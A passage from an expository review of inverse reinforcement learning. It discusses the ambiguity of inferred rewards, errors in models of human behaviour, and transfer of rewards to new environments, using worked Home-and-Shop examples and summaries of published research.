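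Skalse and Abate make a similar distinction between uses of IRL. When the purpose is imitation, the inferred reward does not need to match the demonstrator's intentions, as long as it helps the learner. A match is crucial if IRL is used to find out what someone wants, as in assistance games. A helper that could carry the person straight to the Shop would give her an option that the original environment lacked, and the candidate rewards may assign different values to new options.

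### Ways of choosing one reward

Many uses of IRL still need a single reward function, but more data from the same environment cannot identify it. Maximum likelihood, which many methods use to fit the reward, cannot identify it either, because all the candidates make the data equally probable. The choice between them therefore depends on something other than the data, which may be only the list of features or the starting point of the search.

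Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) survey the usual rules for choosing among rewards that explain the same behaviour in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors* and find no general consensus. Ng and Russell's largest margin is one of these rules. Researchers using adversarial methods often choose a reward that depends only on the state, hoping it will work in other environments. A more recent proposal is to choose the reward that best serves a given application, even if it does not quite fit the demonstrations.

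Economists usually add a normalisation, which fixes part of the reward in advance. The assumption that moving pays nothing, which recovered the true reward in Rawat and Rust's two-step method, is an example. Van der Laan and colleagues generalise it. It is enough to know, for each state, the average reward under some reference policy, and they give a formula for the one reward that then fits. If the reference policy always moves and the average is zero, the formula returns the original reward of the two-place world. If the reference policy chooses between staying and moving at random and the average is again zero, it returns this reward instead:

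| | Stay | Move |
|---|---|---|
| At Home | −0.225 | 0.225 |
| In the Shop | 0.725 | −0.725 |

Both answers fit the percentages perfectly, but in the second one the person dislikes staying at Home. A normalisation therefore needs a good reason behind it. Van der Laan and colleagues suggest that an outside option, such as not buying anything, may reasonably count as zero. Separate data with measurements of the reference policy's reward are better, because the observer then doesn't have to assume that reward.

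Restricting the form of the reward can also narrow the choice, and behaviour can sometimes contradict such a restriction, though it can never contradict a normalisation. Suppose the reward depends only on the place, with *s* for each step in the Shop and *h* for each step at Home. A perfect demonstrator's behaviour fitted (*s*, *h*) = (1, 0) and (7, 2) equally well. A Boltzmann-rational person with temperature 1 would leave Home 71 percent of the time under (1, 0) and 99 percent under (7, 2), so an observer could easily tell the two apart. Only a constant added to both numbers stays unknown. But a reward of this form implies that she is exactly as likely to stay when in the Shop as to leave when at Home. The person in the example stays in the Shop 87 percent of the time, so the observer would learn that the restriction is wrong.

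Shehab and colleagues use restrictions of this kind for rewards that change over time. A thirsty animal, for example, may explore, then look for water and finally go home. Changing rewards are harder to infer because the potential can be chosen separately at every time step. To reduce this freedom, one of their methods looks for the reward that fits the behaviour with the fewest switches. It works backwards from the last step, keeping the same reward as long as that reward can explain the behaviour and then starting a new one. They prove that this greedy procedure finds the smallest possible number of switches in a reasonable time.

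Their other method assumes that the reward at every moment is a mixture of a few features, which are not known in advance. They tested it on a grid of 25 squares with one feature for being at home and one for being at the water. Infinitely many sets of features can describe the same changing reward, so the researchers aligned the recovered features with the true ones before comparing them. After this alignment, the recovered features looked almost exactly like the true ones. This shows that the method found the right family of mixtures, but not that it would have identified home and water by itself.

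Shehab and colleagues assume the planner is known, so Armstrong and Mindermann's objection to simplicity does not apply. A preference for few switches can still mislead if a person's wishes change gradually or often.

Imperfect data add a separate difficulty, because small errors in the estimated policy can hide the simple structure that these methods look for. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies how such errors carry over into the reward when a least-squares rule selects it, and proves guarantees for finite samples. Shehab and colleagues tested their method on the same 25-square grid, with rewards that switched five times in 50 steps. Given the exact policy, it found every switch. With 200,000 recorded trajectories it found about one on average, and with a million it found between three and four. It recovered all five reliably only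 with eight million trajectories, far more than anyone could record from one person. It needed that many partly because the researchers required 99.99 percent confidence and designed the method to choose simpler explanations when it has less data.

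## How accurate the model of the human has to be

The results on potential shaping assume that the observer has exactly the right behavioural model. Nobody has such a model of people, and Skalse and Abate point out that building a complete one would mean answering many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. Outside very narrow domains, the model will always be somewhat wrong. IRL can still work if small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward. But if a tiny error can produce a completely wrong reward, a good model of people may be no safer than a crude one.

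### Options, beliefs and plans

In an essay on the pitfalls of IRL, Steinhardt and Evans write that an observer can be wrong about which actions a person can take, what she knows, and what she is planning in the long run.

Suppose a woman likes the Shop but wrongly believes that the road there is blocked, so she thinks she can only stay at Home. A program assumes she knows the road is open and starts with the three equally likely candidate rewards from the earlier Bayesian example. After watching her stay at Home for five steps, it gives the Home reward a probability of about 94 percent and the Shop reward less than half a percent. If the program modelled her belief correctly, all three rewards would remain equally likely, because she would have stayed at Home under any of them.

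Steinhardt and Evans give similar examples from ordinary life. Someone walks to a café that has already closed, and a program that assumes she knew this infers that she wanted a walk. Someone keeps forgetting his passwords, and the program infers that he enjoys resetting them. Similarly, if the program is wrong about which actions are available, a person who cannot do something looks like a person who prefers not to. Skalse and Abate cite Rachel Freedman and colleagues, who show that wrong assumptions about people's options can be catastrophic for the inferred reward.

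Long-term plans are difficult to infer because a wrong explanation can predict almost everything a person does. If someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100, a program that assumes she enjoys the task is right 99 percent of the time. A program that accounts for the goal could be right every time, but a few small errors in its model would make it look worse than the wrong explanation. Steinhardt and Evans argue that the correct explanation does not always predict the details better, even if the way people work usually shows what they are working towards. In language modelling, for example, simple models that treated text as a chain of words predicted the next word better than models based on grammar.

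In another simulation, a procrastinator named Alice had nine days to finish a task and did it on the last one. After six days, a program that allowed only for random mistakes was very confident that she did not care about the task. When she finished it, the program attributed all her behaviour to random mistakes, and its estimate of how much she cared returned to roughly where it had started. A program that also considered hyperbolic discounting never became confident that she did not care.

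### Errors that the standard models tolerate

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out exactly which errors the standard behavioural models can tolerate. They assume the program has unlimited data, so it knows the person's policy perfectly. The program then looks for a reward that would produce this policy if its model of her were right. Under their strictest standard, a model tolerates an error if every reward found this way ranks all policies in the same order as her true reward.

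By this standard, the Boltzmann-rational model tolerates a wrong noise level. If a person's temperature is 2 and the program assumes 1, it infers rewards half as large as the true ones, but these rank the policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate prove that the model tolerates no other kind of error. The same is true of the noisy model that IRL shares with econometrics.

Even a small departure from uniform noise breaks the guarantee. Suppose the person in the world of Home and Shop is more distracted at Home, with a temperature of 2 there and 1 in the Shop. A program that assumes a temperature of 1 everywhere infers from her hesitation at Home that she gets a reward of 0.45 for each step she stays there, when the true reward is 0. It still concludes correctly that she should go to the Shop. But it ranks staying at Home forever above moving at every step, although both are worth nothing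 to her.

The optimality model tolerates no error. It fails the standard even when it is correct, because perfect behaviour generally doesn't reveal how the worse policies rank. A machine that only needs the best policy can tolerate more error in its model of the human. The Boltzmann-rational model treats the most frequent action in each state as the best one, so it identifies the best policies whenever people choose the best action more often than any other. This is true of the distracted person but not of the woman who thinks the road is blocked.

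### A discount factor that is wrong by 0.01

A yes-or-no standard cannot separate small errors from large ones, so Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, used a STARC distance instead. The distance is 0 when two rewards rank all policies the same way, 1 when they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 for almost any two rewards picked at random. Skalse and Abate prove that if the program's discount factor differs from the person's at all, nobody can guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward and the person's. The theorem covers every behavioural model that potential shaping leaves unchanged, including all the standard ones, and every environment in which actions affect what happens next.

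The two-place world shows how this can happen. Someone with a discount factor of 0.9 always goes to the Shop and stays there, and a program assumes that her discount factor is 0.89. Among the rewards that fit her behaviour is this one:

| | Stay | Move |
|---|---|---|
| At Home | 0 | 178 |
| In the Shop | −21 | −200 |

This reward is the original one after potential shaping with a potential of 200 in the Shop and the wrong discount factor, 0.89. With that discount factor, going from Home to the Shop and staying there is worth about 8.1, more than any other policy. With the correct discount factor, 0.9, it is worth 178 − 189 = −11, so the agent would stay at Home.

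Only a large potential causes this much harm. With a potential below 90, the agent would still go to the Shop, so a program biased toward small rewards would avoid the problem here. Skalse and Abate likewise suggest that restricting the candidate rewards might rule out such cases, but the restricted set must still contain the true reward. Measuring the discount factor more carefully instead would be difficult, since published estimates for people vary widely.

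Small errors about the dynamics cause the same problem. Suppose the bus from Home reaches the Shop 90 percent of the time and otherwise returns Home, but the program's model uses 89 percent. A reward of −120 for reaching the Shop and 980 for ending up back Home averages 1 per ride at 89 percent, which would explain why someone takes the bus. At 90 percent it averages −10, so a machine that maximised this reward would avoid the bus.

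### Opposite rewards behind almost the same behaviour

Even if every parameter is right, the program may be slightly wrong about the person's policy, either because her behaviour departs a little from the model or because the record is finite. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous behavioural model can guarantee that a small error in the policy causes only a small error in the inferred reward. A model is continuous if a small change in the reward never causes a sudden jump in behaviour, and both noisy models meet this condition.

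People with opposite rewards can behave almost identically if they care very little either way. Suppose one Boltzmann-rational person gets 0.001 for each step she stays in the Shop, while another loses 0.001. With a temperature of 1, the first stays in the Shop 50.05 percent of the time and the second 49.98 percent. Their rewards rank all policies in opposite orders, but an observer would need millions of observations to tell the two people apart. Excluding small rewards does not solve the problem, because adding the same potential shaping to both rewards can make them arbitrarily large without changing either person's behaviour.

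In this example the confusion does almost no harm, since neither person cares much where she is. The STARC distance does not depend on the scale of the rewards, so this mistake counts as the worst possible one. That makes sense if the observer cannot know how much a person cares, but it also makes the theorem sound more alarming than some of the cases it is based on.

All these theorems describe the worst case. A model has no guarantee if the program could confuse even a single pair of rewards, though the program might infer nearly every other reward correctly. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this and describe a way to weaken the requirement. For example, if people's rewards are probably simple and the program looks for simple rewards, the guarantee only has to hold among simple rewards. Someone would then have to show that it does, and that real people's rewards are simple.

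### When a better model does help

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also begin with a worst case but reach a more hopeful conclusion. They describe the reward by a list of parameters, θ, and the program chooses the θ that makes the recorded actions most probable. They prove that when actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel, a person can behave almost exactly as the program assumes and still cause a squared error in θ more than half the largest possible. The proof constructs a person who departs from the program's assumptions at precisely the recorded actions. If the record shows her turning the wheel by 12.37 degrees, her policy has a spike at that angle, so narrow that it barely changes the policy as a whole. Real people are unlikely to depart from the assumptions at exactly the recorded actions.

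Under a further condition, the damage stays in proportion to the error in the model:

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the person's policy and the model

The divergence is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and Hong and colleagues average it over the states the person visits. The condition, strong log-concavity, requires the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against θ, to form a single hill with a curvature of at least c everywhere. Roughly, if raising a reward makes an action less likely, raising it further must never make the action more likely again. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates this condition, even though it sounds natural. The bound is also weak when c is small.

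The wrong discount factor does much less harm in Hong and colleagues' setting. Suppose the program is told that only staying in the Shop is rewarded, and has to infer the size of the reward. If it uses the econometric model with a discount factor of 0.89 instead of 0.9, it infers a reward slightly above the true value of 1 but below 1.01. The earlier failure was possible only because the program could assign any reward to each of the four actions. Hong and colleagues rule this out by assuming that exactly one θ fits best.

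Skalse and Abate object that this assumption is false in most real cases, and that Hong and colleagues do not establish when log-concavity holds. They also reject the measure of error because it compares the parameters directly and so ignores how the rewards rank policies. Hong and colleagues themselves say that a better measure is needed, as well as an analysis that includes ambiguity. The two sets of theorems don't contradict each other, because Hong and colleagues ask how well a program can fill in a mostly known reward, while Skalse and Abate allow for almost any reward.

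The experiments by Hong and colleagues also had only one unknown number each. In three small grid worlds, moves went astray 30 percent of the time, and the unknown was the reward for reaching a goal past lava. A nearer stopping place gave a reward of 1. Some simulated people underestimated how often their moves would go astray, and others cared too little about the future. In the video game Lunar Lander, the unknown was the position of the landing pad, and simulated players misjudged their engines or had not finished learning. In all these tests, small errors in the model of the human led to small errors in the inferred reward.

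Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players and used it as the true human policy. As they mixed more of this policy into a model that assumed nearly perfect play, the inferred position of the landing pad became steadily more accurate. This is good evidence that a better model helps when a single number in the reward is unknown, but the best model in the series was the same policy that stood in for the people, and no real observer would have access to it. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan in which wrong models caused large errors in the inferred reward and more accurate ones reduced them.

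### People who are still learning

Several groups have since tried to model specific ways people depart from noisy rationality. For example, a viewer who is still finding out which films she likes will try many she doesn't enjoy, and ordinary IRL would treat these choices as preferences or noise. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* shows that a program can cope with this by counting how often she has chosen each option and taking the logarithms of the counts. This works if her choices are Boltzmann-rational given her current estimates and those estimates improve quickly enough.

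Suppose she chose a thriller on 60 of her first 100 evenings, a comedy on 30 and a drama on 10. With a temperature of 1, the program infers that a thriller is worth ln(60/30) = 0.69 more to her than a comedy, and a comedy ln(30/10) = 1.10 more than a drama. Her early experiments distort these figures less as the record grows. If her total error grows with the square root of the number of evenings, the program's total error grows at about the same rate, so its average error roughly halves each time the record quadruples. The program doesn't need a model of how she learns. However, the guarantee is weak for options she rarely chooses, and the paper contains no experiments.

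### Drivers who overlook things

Drivers cannot attend to everything on the road. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) assume that a driver plans with a picture of the scene that contains only some of the objects. Drivers tend to choose pictures that lead to good plans and contain few objects, but they may also have habits, such as ignoring ice because they learned to drive in southern California.

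Banerjee and colleagues tested ordinary IRL on such a driver by simulating one who tended to ignore ice and recording 100 trips through a small grid with traffic cones, parked cars and ice patches. They gave the IRL program the true reward and let it adjust the discount factor, the amount of noise and an extra reward for driving on ice between cones. The best-fitting model still drove more erratically than the original driver and sometimes missed the goal. The original driver crossed two of the ice patches about equally often, but the fitted one crossed the first and mostly avoided the second. In this case, no setting of the adjustable reward reproduced what the driver did because of not noticing the ice.

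The researchers' own method reverses IRL by taking the reward as known and inferring the habits of attention. They tested it on 1,000 simulated drivers in the grid. It recovered biases about ice and cones well, but biases about parked cars less well. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that even drivers inclined to ignore parked cars usually attend to them, so the bias has little effect on their driving. In a more realistic simulator with ten traffic scenes from Waymo, the self-driving car company, the method recovered the biases of 215 simulated drivers from the equivalent of 12 minutes of driving each. Banerjee and colleagues have not yet tried it on people, or inferred attention and reward together.

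### Information missing from the record

Sometimes the person knew something the observer does not. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of doctors who prescribe treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If the records leave out blood pressure, ordinary IRL infers that B is better and that doctors choose the wrong treatment a quarter of the time.

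The method first runs ordinary IRL on the recorded data and holds the resulting reward fixed. For each patient, it then searches for the smallest adjustments to this reward that would make the doctors' decisions look nearly optimal. The size of the adjustments estimates how much information may be missing.

In simulated journeys where a hidden signal indicated whether each traveller should turn left or right, ordinary IRL correctly predicted 67.9 percent of actions at the turning point, and the adjusted version predicted 99.6 percent. The average adjustment was 1.2 when one hidden signal controlled one turn, 1.1 when it controlled two, and 2.7 when two independent signals each controlled one turn. The size of the adjustment therefore depended on the amount of hidden information, not just the number of affected decisions.

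Benac and colleagues also applied the method to real intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure. With every recorded variable, ordinary IRL matched 63.2 percent of the clinicians' decisions and the adjusted version matched 89.4 percent, with an average adjustment of 5.6. When the program was given only the time, the average adjustment rose to 13.7. Adding variables that hardly predict treatment barely changed it.

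The higher match is unsurprising, because a separate adjustment for every patient can fit almost any behaviour. The size of the adjustment is more informative, but it depends on the assumption that clinicians act nearly optimally. If they made mistakes, the method would attribute those to missing information too. The method also doesn't change the reward that ordinary IRL inferred for all patients. It can therefore indicate that a reward inferred from hospital records is unreliable, but it doesn't supply a better one.

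### Foresight that varies with the situation

Most IRL methods assume that people take the whole future into account, though people usually look only a few steps ahead, and how far they look depends on the situation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) presents an adversarial method that models this limited, varying foresight. The method trains several planners that share one reward but add it up over different numbers of steps, each with a rough estimate for whatever comes later. Another network learns how much weight to give each planner in each situation.

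Kim and colleagues used data from 52 people who crossed a simulated road on foot and 47 who overtook cars on a simulated highway. The table shows how often each method's most probable action matched the person's action in episodes held out from training.

| Method | Crossing the road | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL, unlimited foresight | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| The same limited foresight everywhere | 61.0% | 65.4% |
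| Foresight that varies only between episodes | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Foresight that varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Direct imitation, no reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Most of the improvement over standard IRL came simply from limiting foresight among the road-crossers, while more of it came from letting foresight vary among the drivers. Direct imitation unsurprisingly predicted best in both tasks, since it only has to fit the actions, not explain them by a reward.

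The new model changed the inferred reward much less than it changed the predictions. The rewards inferred by the new and standard methods had a correlation of about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for overtaking, only slightly below the 0.80 and 0.87 between repeated runs of the new method. The inferred reward did not simply copy people's behaviour, however. When the researchers divided the crossing task into ten kinds of situation, the inferred reward was higher for stepping forward than for waiting in all ten, although people waited more often in six. But nobody knows what reward the participants were pursuing, so the better predictions cannot show whether the new reward is closer to it than the old one.

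## Whether an inferred reward works in a new environment

The main argument for inferring a reward instead of copying a policy is that the reward still applies when the environment changes. Cao and colleagues cite Robert Lucas, who made a version of this argument in economics in 1976. But an inferred reward only helps in a new environment if it is the right one, and many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour.

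### A door that sticks

One of the rewards that fit behaviour in the world of Home and Shop gives 9 for choosing Move at Home, −10 for choosing Move in the Shop, and 0 for staying in either place. It is the true reward after potential shaping. Suppose the Shop's door now sticks, so a move from Home succeeds only one time in ten and otherwise leaves the agent at Home. Leaving the Shop is as easy as before.

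Under the true reward, an agent in the Shop should stay there, which is worth 10. An agent with the inferred reward gets 9 every time it tries the door, whether or not the door opens. If it moves at every step, the Bellman equation gives

V(Home) = 9 + 0.9 × (0.1 × V(Shop) + 0.9 × V(Home))

V(Shop) = −10 + 0.9 × V(Home)

The solution gives a value of about 74 for Home and 57 for the Shop, while staying in the Shop forever is worth 0. The agent therefore leaves the Shop, spends about ten steps trying to get back in, and leaves again as soon as it succeeds, which gives it a true return of zero.

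This is consistent with the proof by Ng, Harada and Russell that potential shaping is safe in every environment, because in their version the agent receives the potential of the state it actually reaches. If the 9 were a reward for arriving, a failed attempt would earn nothing and the agent would stay in the Shop. Before the door began to stick, every attempt succeeded, so the demonstrator's behavior could not show whether she cared about attempting or arriving. A program that infers a reward over states and actions, as many do, has to attach the 9 to the attempt.

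The size of the potential determines how much the door has to change before the agent makes the wrong choice. With the potential of 10 used here, the agent stays in the Shop as long as the door fails less than about 21 percent of the time. With a potential of 100, which fits the original behaviour just as well, the limit is about 2 percent.

### Watching the same person in two environments

Suppose an observer watches a noisily rational person before and after the door begins to stick, and models her with the equations that IRL shares with econometrics, at a temperature of 1. While the door works, a person with the true reward and a person with the shaped reward both stay in the Shop 84 percent of the time. Once it sticks, the person with the true reward stays 96 percent of the time and the person with the shaped reward leaves more than 99 percent of the time, so the observer can tell them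 apart within a few steps.

Algebra also rules out all the other wrong candidates. In each environment, every reward that fits her behaviour differs from the true one by potential shaping. Let the potentials of Home and Shop be *h* and *s* when the door works, and *h′* and *s′* when it sticks. The table shows what shaping adds to each reward.

| Choice | Door works | Door sticks |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at Home | −0.1*h* | −0.1*h′* |
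| Stay in the Shop | −0.1*s* | −0.1*s′* |
| Leave the Shop | 0.9*h* − *s* | 0.9*h′* − *s′* |
| Move from Home | 0.9*s* − *h* | 0.09*s′* − 0.19*h′* |

A reward that fits in both environments must have the same entries in both columns. The first two rows then give *h* = *h′* and *s* = *s′*, so the two potentials are the same. The last row becomes 0.81*s* = 0.81*h*, so the potential must also be equal in both places. Shaping with such a potential only adds a constant to every reward, which never changes which actions are best.

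Cao and colleagues proved more generally that two environments determine the reward up to a constant if they differ enough that equations like these have no other solution. With *n* states and *k* actions, there are *nk* equations for 2*n* unknown potentials, so this condition usually holds if actions have sufficiently different effects in the two environments. Observing the same person under two known discount factors can also work, even if the dynamics stay the same.

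A reward transfers perfectly to a whole range of new dynamics only if the observer knows it up to a constant. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved this in earlier work, which they cite in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of ambiguity. The remaining constant is part of the first kind, representational ambiguity. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states express the same preferences as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, much as a price can be in dollars or cents. No experiment can remove this ambiguity, and there is no need to remove it. The second kind is experimental ambiguity, which the observer can remove by watching the person in a more informative environment. The sticking door removes ambiguity of this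 kind.

They studied perfect demonstrators and rewards that depend only on the state. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, however many environments the observer tries, so they require a program to be right only about demonstrators who prefer some states to others.

### Small errors and large losses

The algebra assumes that the observer knows the person's policy exactly. If the observer has only a finite record of the person's behaviour, the inferred reward will be slightly wrong, and an agent that optimises it may end up in the states where the error is largest.

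Suppose a program learns rewards for single steps from a demonstrator who almost always stays in the Shop and stays at Home on one step in a thousand. The program gets every reward right except that it gives 2 for staying at Home instead of 0. Its average error on the demonstrator's steps is 0.002. But an agent that maximises this reward leaves the Shop and stays at Home forever, which results in a regret of 10. Low error on the training data doesn't guarantee low regret after optimisation, because optimisation changes which situations the agent is in.

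IRL has some protection against this mistake because it tests a reward against the whole policy. Under the faulty reward, the demonstrator would be giving up 8 by staying in the Shop, so an IRL program would reject that reward. This protection applies only in environments where the program has data on her behavior.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example in which even observing someone in two environments doesn't help. Put in terms of Home and Shop, the person likes being in the Shop. In one environment, she has a 75 percent chance of being at Home at the next step whatever she does. In the other, the chance is 25 percent, except that one of her actions at Home raises it slightly. Since her actions hardly matter, she chooses almost at random, and so would someone who hated the Shop. If the action raises the chance by one percentage point, she avoids it 50.2 percent of the time, while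 the person who hates the Shop avoids it 49.8 percent of the time. An observer would need to see roughly 200,000 of her choices at Home to be reasonably sure whether she likes or hates the Shop.

In theory, these two environments identify the reward no matter how small the effect of that one action is, but in practice a program could easily infer the exact negative of the true reward. In a third environment where actions control where the agent goes, the program would try to leave the Shop whenever it could.

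Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no test with a measure of how different two environments are. The changes that potential shaping can make in one environment form a subspace of the space of rewards. The subspaces of any two environments both contain the constant rewards, and the angles between their remaining directions measure how much a second environment helps to identify the reward. If an angle is small, even a tiny error in the estimated behaviour can allow a large error in the inferred reward.

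In the door example, the potential of 10 implies a reward of 9 for trying the door if it always opens. If it opens one time in ten, the implied reward is only 0.9, and the discrepancy of 8.1 is easy to notice. If it opens 99 times in 100, the discrepancy is 0.09, which is easy to mistake for noise.

With this measure, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove two guarantees. If two or more demonstrators share a reward and act in sufficiently different environments, a reward that approximately explains each one's behavior leads to little regret under any dynamics. A reward inferred from one demonstrator is still safe to use after small changes to that demonstrator's environment. Both guarantees require rewards of limited size, which excludes the enormous potentials that would make an agent fail when the door sticks only occasionally.

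### Why other theorems rule transfer out

Skalse and Abate seem to prove the opposite. They show that after any change in the dynamics, even in a single state, some reward that fitted the old behaviour perfectly is as wrong as possible in the new environment, with a STARC distance of 1 from the true reward. This holds for any true reward and for all the standard behavioural models.

The paper's example is a robot on a slippery grid. When the robot tries to go right, it is equally likely to land on the square to its right, the square above that one, or the square below it. The other directions work the same way. The table gives two rewards that depend on where a step ends.

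| Where the step ends | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Up and right | 1 | 3 |
| Right | 1 | −1 |
| Down and right | 1 | 1 |
| Up and left | −1 | −3 |
| Left | −1 | 1 |
| Down and left | −1 | −1 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

Under both rewards, trying to go right earns 1 on average and trying to go left earns −1, so both produce the same behaviour. On a dry grid, where every step goes as intended, the robot goes right under the first reward and left under the second.

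This result is compatible with the positive result by Cao and colleagues, which requires two environments, because Skalse and Abate consider a demonstrator in only one. Skalse and Abate also let rewards depend on where a step ends, which permits the S′-redistribution in the table. They point out that their theorem no longer applies if rewards can depend only on the state and the action. But that restriction alone doesn't make transfer safe, because the agent at the sticking door failed with such a reward.

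Observing behavior in additional environments also helps when the reward depends on an action's outcome, but more environments are needed. Someone who watches passengers take the bus to the Shop at two different breakdown rates can work out separately how the passengers value arriving and how they value being returned Home. An action with three possible outcomes, like a step on the slippery grid, requires at least three environments with different odds.

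The theorem also concerns the worst reward that fits the behaviour, and a program that prefers simple rewards would probably not choose the second reward on the slippery grid, which describes a strange goal. Skalse and Abate prove a similar theorem for changes in the discount factor, but it does not apply if every candidate rewards only a single transition. Such restrictions help only if the true reward satisfies them. The theorem about dynamics therefore seems to show that behaviour in one environment cannot guarantee transfer without further assumptions, not that transfer will normally fail.

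### Choosing where to ask for a demonstration

If some environments are more informative than others, a machine can save people's time by choosing which environments to watch them in. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh study an extreme case where the machine can design any task. In each task, the person chooses between staying in one place and going to a reference place worth 0, and the machine adds a known bonus or penalty for staying.

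Suppose being in the Shop is worth 0.3 to her, and the machine starts with a range of −1 to 1 for that value. With no bonus or penalty she stays, so the value is at least 0. With a penalty of 0.5 she leaves, so it is at most 0.5. With a penalty of 0.25 she stays, so it is at least 0.25. Each demonstration halves the range, which is about 0.002 wide after ten. One demonstration can test every place at once, so the number of demonstrations doesn't grow with the number of places. The method requires the person to choose perfectly and to value the bonuses and penalties on exactly the scale the machine uses.

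Amin and colleagues also consider a machine that cannot choose its tasks. It proposes a policy for each task, and the person demonstrates the right one only if the proposal is bad enough to count as a mistake. The machine may never identify her reward. If the same task keeps coming up, for example, it learns nothing new, but it can repeat what she showed it the first time. The number of mistakes stays below a limit that does not depend on the number of tasks and grows roughly with the square of the number of features in the reward. The limit is high, at about 1,100 mistakes for ten features and a tolerance of 0.1, and the method requires someone to notice every mistake.

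Most people who collect demonstrations are somewhere in between, with a fixed set of environments to choose from. A robotics laboratory can change the weight or friction of an object cheaply, but needs a skilled operator for each demonstration. For this situation, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a method with two phases:

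1. The program asks for demonstrations in each available environment in turn, until its estimate of the reward is good enough to guide further choices.
2. It then calculates how much more each environment could reveal about the parts of the reward it still knows poorly, asks for a demonstration in the most informative one, updates its estimate and repeats.

They prove that the largest regret in any of the available environments then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of demonstrations. The rate is the same for ten environments as for a thousand, although a larger set can make the first phase longer. In an environment outside the set, some error may remain however many demonstrations there are, because good behaviour there may depend on a part of the reward that cannot be inferred from the available environments.

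The experiments used simulated experts. In one experiment, the program had 100 demonstrations from a set of ten random worlds, each with 20 states and five actions. The table gives the largest regret, multiplied by 100, over 1,000 new worlds. The worlds in the first set all differed from one another to a similar degree, while in the second set some differed much more than others.

| Method | Evenly different worlds | Unevenly different worlds |
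|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Both phases | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each world in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward inferred in one world | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Policy copied in one world | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Actively choosing the worlds helped most when they differed unevenly, since some were then nearly redundant. The last two rows show, surprisingly, that a reward inferred in a single world did worse in new worlds than a directly copied policy, which is the reverse of the usual argument for IRL. The largest regret over 1,000 random worlds is a harsh measure, and real environments probably have more in common. Still, the result suggests that a reward's advantage over a copied policy depends on having seen the demonstrator in several environments.

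In a second experiment, the program could choose among 100 mazes with 49 squares each. When it chose mazes actively, it did as well after 20 demonstrations as it did after 100 when it took the mazes in turn. That result came from the version that skips the first phase, and the theorem doesn't cover that version. The version with both phases caught up after about 60 demonstrations, so the first phase is probably longer than it needs to be.

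The program often chose mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. She then wandered at random, which showed that all the squares she could reach were worth the same to her.

Villin and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the program knows how noisy the expert's choices are. If the expert departs from the assumed model, the guarantee includes an extra error proportional to how far she is from optimal. They have not tested the method on people or on problems too large for exact calculation.

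### Opponents who respond

In a game, each player's environment includes the other players, so when one player changes strategy, the environment changes for the rest. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, by Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), considers a leader who commits to a strategy and a follower who responds to it. In their example, a ranger wants to learn what poachers seek so that he or she can plan better patrols.

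Suppose a poacher chooses between a northern and a southern area, and a ranger patrols each half the time, so the risk of getting caught is the same in both. However long the ranger watches, the poacher's choices show which area he finds more valuable but don't show how much he fears being caught. The ranger needs to know both to predict how much more often the poacher will go south if patrols in the north increase. He could learn how much the poacher fears being caught by patrolling the north 80 percent of the time for a while and seeing how the poacher's choices change.

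Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, no fixed strategy lets the leader learn enough from the follower's responses to guarantee a good strategy later, even with unlimited observations. A leader who keeps choosing informative strategies can reduce the expected loss in proportion to 1/√*K* after *K* observations, so halving the loss takes four times as many observations. In the hardest games, no method can improve on that rate.

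In simulated anti-poaching games, their method roughly matched or beat every alternative, including some that had the advantage of watching players already at a known equilibrium. The theory covers only games in which each round is a single move, and, like Villin and colleagues, they assume linear rewards and known noise. In practice, a patrol chosen for the information it yields may also protect fewer animals while it lasts.

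### When beliefs are hidden too

Even a reward that is correct in every environment is not enough to predict what someone will do in a new one, because their choices also depend on their beliefs. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) examine this problem for AI systems in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They assume that the observer can see how well each outcome scores for the system, and that the system correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the environment where it was observed.

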